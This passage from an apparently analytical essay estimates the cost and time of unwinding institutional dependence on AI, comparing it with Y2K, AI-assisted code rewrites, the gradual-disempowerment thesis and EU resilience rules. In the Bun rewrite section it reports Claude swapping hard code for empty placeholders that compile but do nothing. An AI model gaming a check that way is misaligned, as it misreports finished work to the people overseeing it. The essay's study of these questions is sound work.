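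Retraining accounts for half the cost at the high end, though no single input dominates at the low end. Retraining also determines how long unwinding takes, because a department can write and test a replacement program while the AI is still running but cannot safely switch the AI off until people are ready to take over. The Federal Aviation Administration needed about eighteen months to find and repair most of its 430 critical systems, and a department whose staff still had their skills might be as quick. A department that had to retrain its staff would need three years, with half a year for searching, two years for training and half a year for rehearsal.

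**General removal.** The department takes AI out of all 10,000 functions. Finding, replacing and testing cost the same per function as in a change of supplier, which probably understates the cost of removal. Retraining takes between a week and three months. In the best case, staff without AI produce about 6 percent less, similar to the loss that Bonabi and colleagues measured among programmers during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. In the worst case, AI had doubled what each person could do, so the department needs twice as many people. The ten-year figure assumes that hiring and training slow the work to a third of the Y2K pace.

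Lost output is the largest cost, at 60 percent of the low total and nearly 70 percent of the high one. The table includes only one year of lost output for each function. People may get faster with practice, but they will not replace everything the AI did, so most of the loss would recur every year that the department wanted the same amount of work done. If the twelvefold gain in speed that one official described to Vincent were typical, the extra staff would cost eleven times the present payroll, or $110 billion a year.

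A cheaper option is to stop doing some of the work. A department that used AI to write reports nobody read could drop both the AI and the reports at almost no cost. In some functions, though, payroll is a poor measure of harm because it leaves out effects such as the extra cancers radiologists would miss without AI.

General removal would cost the department between 10 and 145 percent of a year's payroll for the staff concerned. If a fifth of all American workers depended on AI to the same degree, a national removal would cost between 2 and 29 percent of the country's annual pay. Pay makes up a little over half of American output, so the low figure is about 1 percent of a year's output, much the same as Y2K, and the high figure is about 15 percent. At the high end, the main obstacle would be a shortage of workers rather than money. The country would need additional workers equal to a fifth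 of its workforce to do the work by hand, and they would not be available unless AI had put a great many people out of work.

### Could AI do the work more cheaply?

In 2026 programmers began using AI to rewrite entire programs far faster than Y2K teams could. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of websites, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust automatically prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Sumner says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the move would have taken a small team a full year, with no time for new features or security fixes. With AI agents, the rewrite of 535,496 lines took 11 days.

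Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old language should look in the new one. He tried the method on 3 files before using it on all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. One wrote code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth made the corrections. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the results and changing the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, for example, he asked for code that would compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working program. Claude began replacing the difficult parts with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing.

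GitHub moved more slowly, using agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot assistant as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the engineers made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout. Stephen Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports Toub's estimate that it would have taken a whole team a year or two without agents.

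The AI bill at GitHub was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. That leaves out about three weeks of Toub's time and the hours his colleagues spent building and reviewing parts of the code. Bun's rewrite used about $165,000 worth of AI at list prices, or 31 cents per line of the old program.

Putnam and Myers's average of $1.09 a line for Y2K work is a little over $2 in today's money. That also paid for much less work, since programmers searched every line but changed only about one in seventeen. Sumner estimated that doing the job by hand would take three engineers a year. At Putnam and Myers's labour rate, adjusted for inflation, that would cost about $1 million, which is also about $2 a line. On these figures, AI did the work in about a thirtieth of the time and for about a sixth of the price, not counting the cost of Sumner's own time.

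Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, and GitHub sells the assistant it used, so both had reasons to publicise a success. But the new version of Bun has been running inside Anthropic's own programming tool since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

### What made the rewrites work

Bun already had an exceptionally thorough automatic test suite, with more than a million checks. The tests were written in a different language from the program, so they worked on the new version without changes. Whenever the agents broke something, a test failed and they tried again. Few government offices have anything comparable for their software, and there is no automatic test for whether a caseworker's summary left out a crucial fact.

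Without such tests, cheap code saves less than it seems to. Some Y2K tools could find and repair date faults for pennies. But according to AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust*, people still had to check the results laboriously by hand, and many organisations spent the largest part of their budget making sure the repairs had not broken anything else. If testing takes 55 percent of the money, a tool that makes everything else free reduces the total cost by only 45 percent.

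Even Bun's tests missed some faults. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected. In one, a line of code ran in the version programmers use for testing but was missing from the version customers received, because the two languages treat a similar-looking instruction differently. The team has also done 11 rounds of security review since the rewrite.

*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of a million lines of code per engineer per month. The essay calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines within months. Sumner has since exceeded the advertised rate, so the target is clearly possible for a program like Bun. The warning is still reasonable for an old payments system with poor tests, whose current behaviour is the only record of what it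 should do. Engineer's Codex, which is enthusiastic about the new rewrites, accepts that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour.

Removing a model differs from translating a program. The agents at Bun could read the old code line by line and reproduce it, but a model that sorts loan applications has no such code, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can translate into rules. An agent could rewrite the software around the model quite easily, but it would have to invent simpler rules for the sorting, and somebody would have to decide whether the results were acceptable.

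### How much would AI save?

If AI cut the cost of finding, replacing and testing by 80 percent, a little less than Sumner's rewrite suggests, the cost of changing supplier would fall by more than half, to between $0.1 billion and $1.3 billion. General removal would become only 11 to 16 percent cheaper, because most of its cost comes from people doing the work more slowly, which a rewriting tool wouldn't change.

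Better AI could even make removal more expensive, because the more work a model does, the more output an organisation loses by giving it up. Sumner's 11 days replaced three years of engineers' time, so a software company that gave up its coding agents would be about a hundred times slower at this sort of job. Few jobs suit AI as well as this one did, but lost output was already the largest cost.

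Waiting for better tools before starting could save money on the software, but it would make retraining more expensive because people would have longer to forget the work. In 1996 Gartner advised against delaying Y2K repairs, expecting their cost to rise by as much as 50 percent for each year of delay, according to Government Executive's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1996). By 1997 Gartner's own rate had risen only from $1 to $1.10 a line. With AI, the number of functions would also grow during the delay. At 40 percent growth, waiting a year saves money on finding, replacing and testing only if the cost per function falls by more than 29 percent. Recent progress suggests that a fall that large is possible, at least for the software.

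Certification limits how much time faster coding saves. If a replacement system needs a year of security review, it will take more than a year to enter service, even if agents write it in 11 days instead of six months. The Pentagon's reviews went faster than forecast, but it was installing well-known commercial models. Reviewers would know much less about thousands of custom programs written by agents, which would all arrive at about the same time.

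The coding agents doing the rewriting may themselves have to be removed. If the department is only changing supplier, a rival's agents can do the work. In a general removal, it could let the coding agents finish everything else and switch them off last, but its programmers would then have to maintain a great deal of code they had not written. Sumner's team can manage because the new code closely follows the old code, which they knew well.

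If people removed AI because they no longer trusted it, they could not accept its rewritten code without checking it. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new program. Social Security estimated in 1995 that one employee could check about 100,000 lines a year for a single, well-understood fault. At that rate, checking GitHub's program for one kind of fault would take eight people one year, more than three times as long as the agents and their supervisors took to write it.

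## What does this imply for gradual disempowerment?

Any estimate of how long it would take to unwind dependence on AI assumes that somebody has decided to do it. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose the power to make such decisions through a long series of small, sensible-looking steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument, which does not require any AI to seize power or try to.

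### Why institutions serve people

Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the fact that these institutions can't work without people may matter more, though it is less visible.

Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending is about 70 percent. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices, serve in its army and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. These needs give ordinary people leverage, even if they never use it deliberately. For example, states that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

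If AI can do the work, institutions need people less, and people lose some of their leverage over institutions. The closest precedent is the "rentier state", a government that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. It can buy the loyalty of its elite and its army, and has less reason to listen to anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by taxes on AI profits to become less responsive to citizens in the same way. The precedent suggests only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

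Ideas have depended on people too. An ideology that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with that community, which has limited the harm ideologies can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could themselves write, spread and act on ideas.

People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The economy grows and people live comfortably on dividends or state payments, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment may be harder to reverse in time, because for years it would look like prosperity.

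### Why it might be hard to reverse

Competition is the simplest obstacle to unwinding dependence on AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, so even managers who dislike letting AI decide may have to do the same. Countries face the same pressure, especially in defence.

Skills may also start to disappear before AI can replace them. A student who expects AI to do most translation in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to translate, and an employer has little reason to pay for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related problem, the "Missing Junior Loop", in which apprenticeships collapse and beginners no longer gain the experience they need to become experts. It suggests that practice with AI simulations could rebuild some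 of that experience.

Influence can also pass from one part of society to another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more of them. Some remedies for the loss of economic influence also weaken people's influence over the state. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will not go hungry, but they will depend on the state when it no longer needs their taxes. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later essay, Kulveit complains that people who hear about the economic problem expect the state to solve it, and people who hear about the state expect culture or democracy to solve it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time.

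The last obstacle is complexity. If AI systems both draft laws and advise on what they mean, citizens and even politicians may be unable to judge those laws without asking another AI. People are unlikely to demand a reversal if they can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues support these claims with reasoning and historical examples, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and public attitudes. They do not measure how strong each pressure is or how quickly it takes effect. The argument therefore shows how people could lose influence, but not how likely this is.

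### Could society run without AI, and could it decide to?

Dependence on AI can be reversible in two senses. It is operationally reversible if society could still run without AI, and politically reversible if society could still decide to give AI up and enforce that decision.

A country can have the ability to decide to stop using AI without the ability to carry out that decision, or the reverse. Suppose a parliament votes to take AI out of the courts, but no clerks are left who can prepare a case without it. Now suppose the country still has the skilled clerks to run its courts without AI, but every government that proposes the change backs down because AI companies pay most of the taxes.

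Y2K is mainly evidence about the operational question. It shows that large organisations can find and change thousands of systems in a few years. The US Congress also approved emergency funding before most people had seen any damage, which shows that a democracy can act early on a dull technical problem. This political lesson is more limited, because Congress did not have to overrule anyone who wanted to keep two-digit years.

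The Pentagon's removal of Claude was a harder political test, since many users wanted to keep it. The government still prevailed, but it was replacing one company's AI with another's, and the rival suppliers gained from the order. Italy's ban took ChatGPT away from people, but only briefly and soon after they had started using it. None of these governments tried to give up AI that its economy or administration had relied on for years.

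### The conditions that helped Y2K

Nobody could postpone the Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000, so nobody wasted effort lobbying for more time. Unwinding dependence on AI has no such deadline. A government could set one, but it could also extend it, as the Federal Communications Commission did for companies removing Chinese telecom equipment.

People could agree that Y2K was a fault because anyone could check it with a subtraction, but they disagree about whether dependence on AI is a fault. The critical essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, published on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an AI that reliably served human interests. Somebody who believes that will see growing dependence as progress.

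By 1999, no business relied on computers getting the date wrong. Consultants and software companies made their Y2K money from repairs, so if anything they encouraged too much work. AI suppliers, by contrast, earn more as their customers become more dependent, and they can spend some of that money defending this dependence.

**The only advantage of leaving a computer unrepaired was saving the cost of the repair.** Countries such as Italy spent less on Y2K and came through well, but an unrepaired computer did not work any faster than a repaired one. Giving up AI would mean losing a benefit every day while rivals kept it. Suppose two insurers each spend $100 to settle a claim using people and $80 using AI. If both give up AI, each pays $100 and neither gains on the other. If only one does, its costs are 25 percent higher than its rival's. Each would rather the other gave up AI first, even if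 both would like to see it gone.

During Y2K remediation, agencies could rehire retired programmers who knew the old languages, while everyone else carried on with their jobs. Removing AI would rely on the people who used to do the work AI now does, and their skills may have faded.

AI falls short on all five conditions, and its failure on the fourth is probably the most serious. A law could set a deadline, and training could restore some of the expertise, but neither would stop a country from losing business to countries that kept their AI. An international agreement could in principle, but Y2K offers little guidance on how to reach one, because each country had its own reasons to repair its computers whatever the others did.

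### Why electricity hasn't disempowered anyone

None of this proves that dependence leads to disempowerment. People depend on electricity more completely than on any AI model, and a long national blackout would kill many of them. Yet nobody thinks people have lost control of society to the power grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

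Electricity passes this test because it makes no decisions and because the organisations that supply it still need people. A power company needs engineers, paying customers and permission from a government that has to win elections. Electric motors replaced a lot of muscle power, but factories still needed workers and managers.

The gradual disempowerment thesis implies that institutions' dependence on people matters as well as people's dependence on AI. A complete inventory of embedded AI would measure only people's dependence on AI. To measure how far institutions still need people, somebody would have to list the points at which a company, a ministry or an army cannot go ahead without human agreement, and then check whether the people involved could really refuse.

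The two kinds of dependence are connected because people have more influence over something they can do without. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's contract terms because it had other suppliers. A government that could not pay pensions without AI, whoever supplied it, would have to tolerate serious problems before switching the AI off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity "to set and reset goals", and practical dependence makes those goals harder to reset.

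### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual disempowerment scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a new technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

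The resistance Jedlička expects has many precedents. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI has already provoked hunger strikes, union campaigns for protective rules and attempts to sabotage training data. Many of the workers it now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, so he doubts that any loss of influence would be "global and permanent". His "social singularity" is a point at which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of very powerful AI that they redirect its development before it arrives.

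This is a good argument against treating disempowerment as inevitable, but it gives less reason to think resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do not quite treat disempowerment as inevitable, since they believe people can still intervene, but they say little about who would fight whom. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was aimed at. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on AI and who would defend it.

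The timing of resistance matters more than Jedlička allows. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI could remove that leverage. Film and television writers won rules on AI in 2023 because studios still needed their scripts. The same strike would achieve much less once studios could do without writers. Conflict is therefore a source of negative feedback, but it works best early, when fewer people have a reason to join in.

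Differences between countries could help for longer. A country that kept people in charge of its courts or hospitals could later show others how, much as late starters on Y2K borrowed tools from early ones. But it would first have to survive competition with other countries, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies might end up being those whose citizens had the least influence.

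### Is there time to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, but slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Getting from development to deployment takes many steps, such as building products, changing habits, writing rules and reorganising workplaces, and people can intervene at each one.

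Narayanan's conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) compares AI adoption to the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came only after they had rearranged the whole factory around electric power, which took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks a similar reorganization around AI will take decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering.

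If that is right, there is much more time to notice problems and react than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But slow adoption can still end in a much deeper dependence. In the factory example, an owner who had only swapped a steam engine for a generator could have swapped it back. Once the machines, the building and the workers' training were all designed around electric power, going back would have meant rebuilding the factory. Changing course is therefore easiest in the early years.

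Some parts of adoption are also fast, as the Internal Revenue Service's rapidly growing list of AI uses shows. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that listing a use doesn't mean anybody has reorganised their work around it. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on a given day. That figure dates from 2025, but it is still a fair reason not to measure adoption by counting products.

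Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole view may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan says several companies are racing to build such systems, though he doubts that success in the laboratory would quickly put people out of work.

The two sides are closer on which outcomes they want to avoid. Narayanan says a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be "already dystopian", even if the AI had good aims. He also warns of a "dependence spiral", in which a person uses AI for tasks they haven't mastered and loses the little skill they had. The two sides disagree mostly about whether people will use the time they have. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their framework as a prescription as well as a prediction, so it can't by itself show that people will.

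### Who would lose power?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* mainly objects that some people will still own things even if people lose their wages. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. A few people would probably become extremely powerful, while the leaders of the top states and AI companies stay in charge. Those leaders would also have AI advisers to warn them of danger and be few enough to strike a deal. The critic guesses that if researchers work out how to make AI do what people want, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

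Kulveit and colleagues mention one reason to doubt that owners are safe. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages, but lost power to entrepreneurs because the new wealth came from other sources. Kulveit adds in a later essay that powerful companies and governments will create the most capable AI, so it may serve their aims rather than those of any particular person.

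The critic also makes the strongest case for the other side. Suppose about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling models that tell unwelcome truths, and eventually the companies' own staff and governments believe the flattery too. By the time anyone sees the danger, too many parties distrust one another to reach a deal. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected, though still not very likely.

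The objection is less reassuring about reversibility than it first appears. If a few hundred people keep their power and everyone else loses theirs, the only people who can still decide to give up AI are those who gain most from keeping it.

The critic also argues that a gradual danger, unlike a sudden coup, leaves time to study it and respond as it appears. Quiggin gave roughly the same advice on Y2K, which was to fix most systems only when they failed. This approach works if people notice the failure and can still repair it. The Sheffield laboratory shows how a failure can go unnoticed, and the gradual disempowerment thesis is largely a set of reasons why people might be unable to repair one.

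### Are institutions already too weak?

A pessimist could make the opposite objection, that the thesis is too optimistic about today's institutions. Kulveit and colleagues' first claim is that these institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. If governments are already too weak or too captured by private interests to correct their mistakes, AI would speed up an existing decline, and there would be less time to act than the thesis implies.

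Some evidence supports this. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far from pessimists, note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. The IRS stopped checking the quality of its AI list when it lost staff.

An institution that is bad at improving itself can evidently still manage an urgent repair. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs that same air traffic control system, finished its Y2K work in time despite a very late start. But it had a deadline and a fault that everyone agreed on, and a weak institution probably needs those more than a strong one does.

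### Unwinding time and warning time

Reversal fails when unwinding time is longer than warning time. Unwinding time is how long it takes to find, replace and test the affected systems and to restore the staff and skills to manage without them. Warning time is the time between general agreement that a technology must be removed and the point when it is too late to prevent the harm.

The US government had about 31 months of warning for its Y2K work, if we date agreement on the problem from the first progress reports in May 1997. Agencies used nearly all of that time. A lone warning gives people time only if others believe it, so the count doesn't start with Bemer's 1979 article, which hardly anyone acted on.

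With AI, waiting would leave less warning time and make unwinding take longer. For example, the department in the cost estimate has 10,000 functions that use AI and can make 3,000 removals a year, but the number of functions grows 40 percent a year until removals start. This example also assumes that the harm becomes unavoidable in exactly ten years.

| Years before agreement | Unwinding time | Warning time |
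|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 4.7 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 6.5 years | 8 years |
| 3 | 9.1 years | 7 years |
| 4 | 12.8 years | 6 years |

The last safe moment to start comes after about two years and five months, when the harm is still more than seven years away. The figure depends on invented inputs, and growth of 40 percent can't last forever. But whenever dependence is growing quickly, it will be too late to reverse it long before the harm arrives. A department that needed to remove AI only from its most critical functions could start later.

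In reality, nobody would know the ten-year figure. Y2K teams knew their deadline, but the point at which people lose the power to reverse course might be obvious only afterwards. People could also be slow to agree that they need to act, since relative disempowerment would look like prosperity, and any time spent overcoming opposition would leave less time for the unwinding itself.

Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a similar limit, called the "reversibility threshold". Beyond it, rebuilding human skills would cost so much more than using AI that no institution would rationally pay for it. Sahoo expects the threshold to depend on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated to it and how widely they have lost skills, but gives no figure. On this view, a society could have plenty of time to reduce its dependence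 on AI and still fail to do so, because in every budget the money seemed better spent elsewhere.

### Signs that the threshold is getting closer

Some signs would show that dependence on AI was becoming slower to unwind. Employers might stop hiring trainees for work that AI does, or redesign jobs so that there is no manual version to return to. Governments that ordered an AI system removed might keep extending the deadline.

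Other signs would show people losing the ability to notice problems or act on them. One is AI systems checking other AI systems when nobody can judge either. Another is a complaints process that rarely changes a decision. Sahoo calls this "legitimacy laundering", because an institution that appears to listen to objections can then hand over even more to AI. Counting the decisions that complaints overturn would therefore be better than counting the places to complain.

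Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much institutions still need people. Economists could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. Researchers could also track the share of widely consumed culture that people still create, and the complexity of laws. Tracking the share of tax revenue that comes from wages would also be useful, and governments already have the data.

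*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, points to a subtler sign of disempowerment. Teams working with AI might produce work that reflects different values from the work people produce without it, and still outcompete those people because they are faster. A small example would be a newspaper whose AI-assisted articles sold better but no longer reflected what its journalists believed.

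Most of these signs could have innocent explanations. Laws were growing longer before AI could draft them, and labour's share of income can fall for many reasons. A failed attempt at reversal would be a stronger sign. If voters in several countries clearly wanted AI out of some function and elected governments that promised to remove it, but the AI remained in use, that would cast serious doubt on political reversibility. Evidence that the threshold was still some way off would be good if even one country removed an AI system that was cheap, popular with its users and years old, and managed well without it.

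## What would keep removal possible?

An organisation is more likely to manage without AI later if it prepares for the AI's removal while installing it. Pendleton and colleagues apply this idea to American critical infrastructure, such as power, transport and communications, in a study that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026. They want governments and businesses to adopt their remedies before AI makes it both "difficult and prohibitively costly to reverse course".

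### AI in power and water

The study draws on a year of research and long experience of adding digital technology to critical systems. Its main precedent is the connection of utilities' systems to the internet, which began in the 1990s and has left utilities struggling with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think AI is repeating the pattern with more at stake. A faulty model at a bank might trigger a needless fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility could cut off electricity or water.

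They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, and the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. After a long blackout, operators might have to restart the grid without AI because the data centres had no power either. Backup generators would help for a while, but a grid operator would be wise to keep people who can restart the grid without AI.

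Part of the case for acting now is that companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Pendleton and colleagues think this boom can cover the cost of making AI more resilient. That is plausible, since a customer can negotiate exit terms more easily before signing a contract than after rebuilding its work around the product. But the companies spending the money are also racing one another, and Pendleton and colleagues note "antiregulation reflexes" in the United States, so even if the money is available, people may have little reason to spend it on these precautions.

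### Exit plans for banks

European financial firms already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. DORA applies to outside technology services in general, which would normally include an AI model that a supplier hosts.

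The text the European Union adopted in 2022 requires a firm to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. The contract must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps the service running.

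*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.3.2024* (2024) requires a separate, documented exit plan for each of these contracts. The plan must be realistic and have a timetable that fits the contract. The firm must test it periodically and consider what it would do if the service stopped for a long time, worked badly or ended unexpectedly.

These requirements are serious and go further than most Y2K contingency planning did, but they could still leave a bank with nobody who can do the work. A bank could bring an AI service "in-house" by running a downloadable model on its own computers, which would be substitution rather than removal. The only skills the Commission's rules require firms to maintain are those needed to oversee their suppliers. Someone who can judge whether an AI company is keeping to its contract may not know how to assess a loan application.

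The transition period also depends on the old service being safe to use while the firm moves. That works when the firm is leaving over a price dispute or because the supplier is closing down. But a bank that found its model had been rejecting good applicants for months would not want another six months of the same service.

Firms may also struggle to obtain the terms they need. When European regulators consulted on the detailed rules in 2023, some respondents stressed that financial firms had little power to negotiate the more demanding requirements. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from the vendor Copla that many firms mistake a right to end the contract for a workable exit. Copla has a commercial interest in making exit planning sound difficult, but the Pentagon's experience suggests it is right, because ending the use of Claude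 there took seven months even though President Trump could order it in a day.

Even good plans could fail if many banks used them at once. DORA partly addresses this by letting European regulators designate some technology suppliers as critical and supervise them directly. When choosing these suppliers, regulators consider how many important institutions rely on each one and how hard switching would be. They can then examine whether the supplier makes it practical for customers to move their data and programs elsewhere.

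The United States has a narrower rule for government purchases. OMB's 2025 guidance on buying AI tells federal agencies to avoid becoming locked in to one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data and models. The guidance does not bind private power companies or hospitals, and being able to switch suppliers helps only with substitution.

### The power to stop a system

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

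The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisations must also suspend a system that presents a risk and tell the relevant parties, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024).

None of this applies yet, because it has been postponed to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

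The same regulation narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in infrastructure counts as high-risk. The definition now depends on the supplier's intended purpose and excludes AI meant only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience. Suppose a water company buys AI to reduce its pumping costs, and after five years its engineers can no longer balance the network without it. The water supply could then depend on a system that doesn't count as a safety component.

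A larger gap is that Article 14 covers stopping the system but not what happens next. A benefits office could stop a faulty model, comply fully with the law, and still have 40,000 applications waiting and nobody trained to read them. Managers who know this will hesitate to stop the model, so the legal power to do so is much less useful without fallback capacity.

The act comes closest to protecting a human skill in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This keeps them practising part of the task, although they check the machine's answer instead of finding the person themselves. National or EU law can waive the double check for police, border and asylum work, where many of these systems are likely to be used.

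### Four ways to prepare

An organisation could do more than the law requires by using several suppliers, keeping a current inventory, rehearsing work without AI, and paying some people to keep doing the task unaided. There seem to be no good figures for what these measures cost, so the table applies them to the 500 critical functions of the imaginary government department, whose 5,000 staff cost $500 million a year.

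| Measure | Helps with substitution? | Helps with removal? | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Yes | No | $10–100 million to set up |
| Current inventory | Yes | Only with finding the AI | Unknown |
| One week a year without AI | A little | Yes | Up to $10 million a year |
| One person in ten working unaided | A little | Yes | $25–50 million a year |

Preparing a model from a second supplier would cost $20,000 to $200,000 per function, assuming it takes as much work as switching to that model. The department would have to repeat some of the testing whenever either model changed. DORA requires firms to weigh the costs and benefits of using different suppliers but does not require them to have two.

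Having several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does, protects an organisation against losing one. It could also make removal harder, because a department with two dependable models has less reason to keep anyone who can work without either.

**Current inventories.** DORA requires firms to keep a register of all their contracts for outside technology services, mark those that support critical functions, report new arrangements to regulators every year, and hand over the full register on request. The register is better than most existing lists of AI, and a regulator could use it to quickly find which banks rely on a particular supplier. But it lists only contracts, so it will miss AI that staff use without permission. To help with removal, an inventory would also need to record who can do each task without AI and when they last did it.

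**Rehearsals.** A one-week rehearsal without AI costs at most a week's pay per person, about $2,000, even if nobody finishes any work. Holding one every year for the 5,000 people in the critical functions would cost at most $10 million a year, or 2 percent of their pay. Training new people from nothing would cost up to $1 billion, as much as a century of rehearsals. A week a year might not be enough, though. It would probably suit people who used to do the job by hand better than new employees, who would first have to learn the task without AI.

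Few hospitals seem to do this. According to Team8 (2026), hospitals can return to manual work in theory, but they rarely rehearse it or have the staff for it, and it often no longer works at scale. Its claim is weak evidence because Team8 invests in technology companies and gives no figures, but it fits what happened to hospitals during ransomware attacks.

The design of a rehearsal matters as much as its length. Some people in the Korean diary study postponed their work, so a useful rehearsal needs real deadlines. Working without AI may also harm patients when the AI catches cancers that doctors would miss. A hospital could avoid this by having radiologists record their own reading of each X-ray before they see the AI's. Patients would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital would learn how well its radiologists perform without it.

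Rehearsals should include rare emergencies too. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI in critical infrastructure can handle the kinds of uncertainty it was trained on but struggles when one failure sets off others. They would limit how far the AI can act alone, with one of four levels of human oversight depending on the task's complexity, its risk and how bad a failure would be. If they are right, people will be needed most in situations that would not come up in a routine week of manual work.

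**Retained staff.** The department could pay one person in each team of ten to work permanently without AI. If AI doubles what people can do, this person produces half as much as a colleague, so the department loses the equivalent of half a salary per team, or $25 million a year across 500 functions. If these people did nothing useful between emergencies, the loss would be $50 million a year.

This measure would preserve somebody on each team who could teach the others. Like the nurse in the Sheffield case, that person might also notice that the AI's results looked wrong. One person working by hand could not keep the service running, since they could produce only about a twentieth of the team's normal output. The cost is harder to justify purely as insurance, because twenty years of idle reserves would cost as much as retraining everyone, and the department would still have to train the other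 nine members of each team.

Rehearsals look like the best value for most critical functions, along with a few retained experts where a mistake could go unnoticed for months. A second supplier is also worth paying for, as long as nobody counts it as preparation for removal.

### Would these reserves survive competition?

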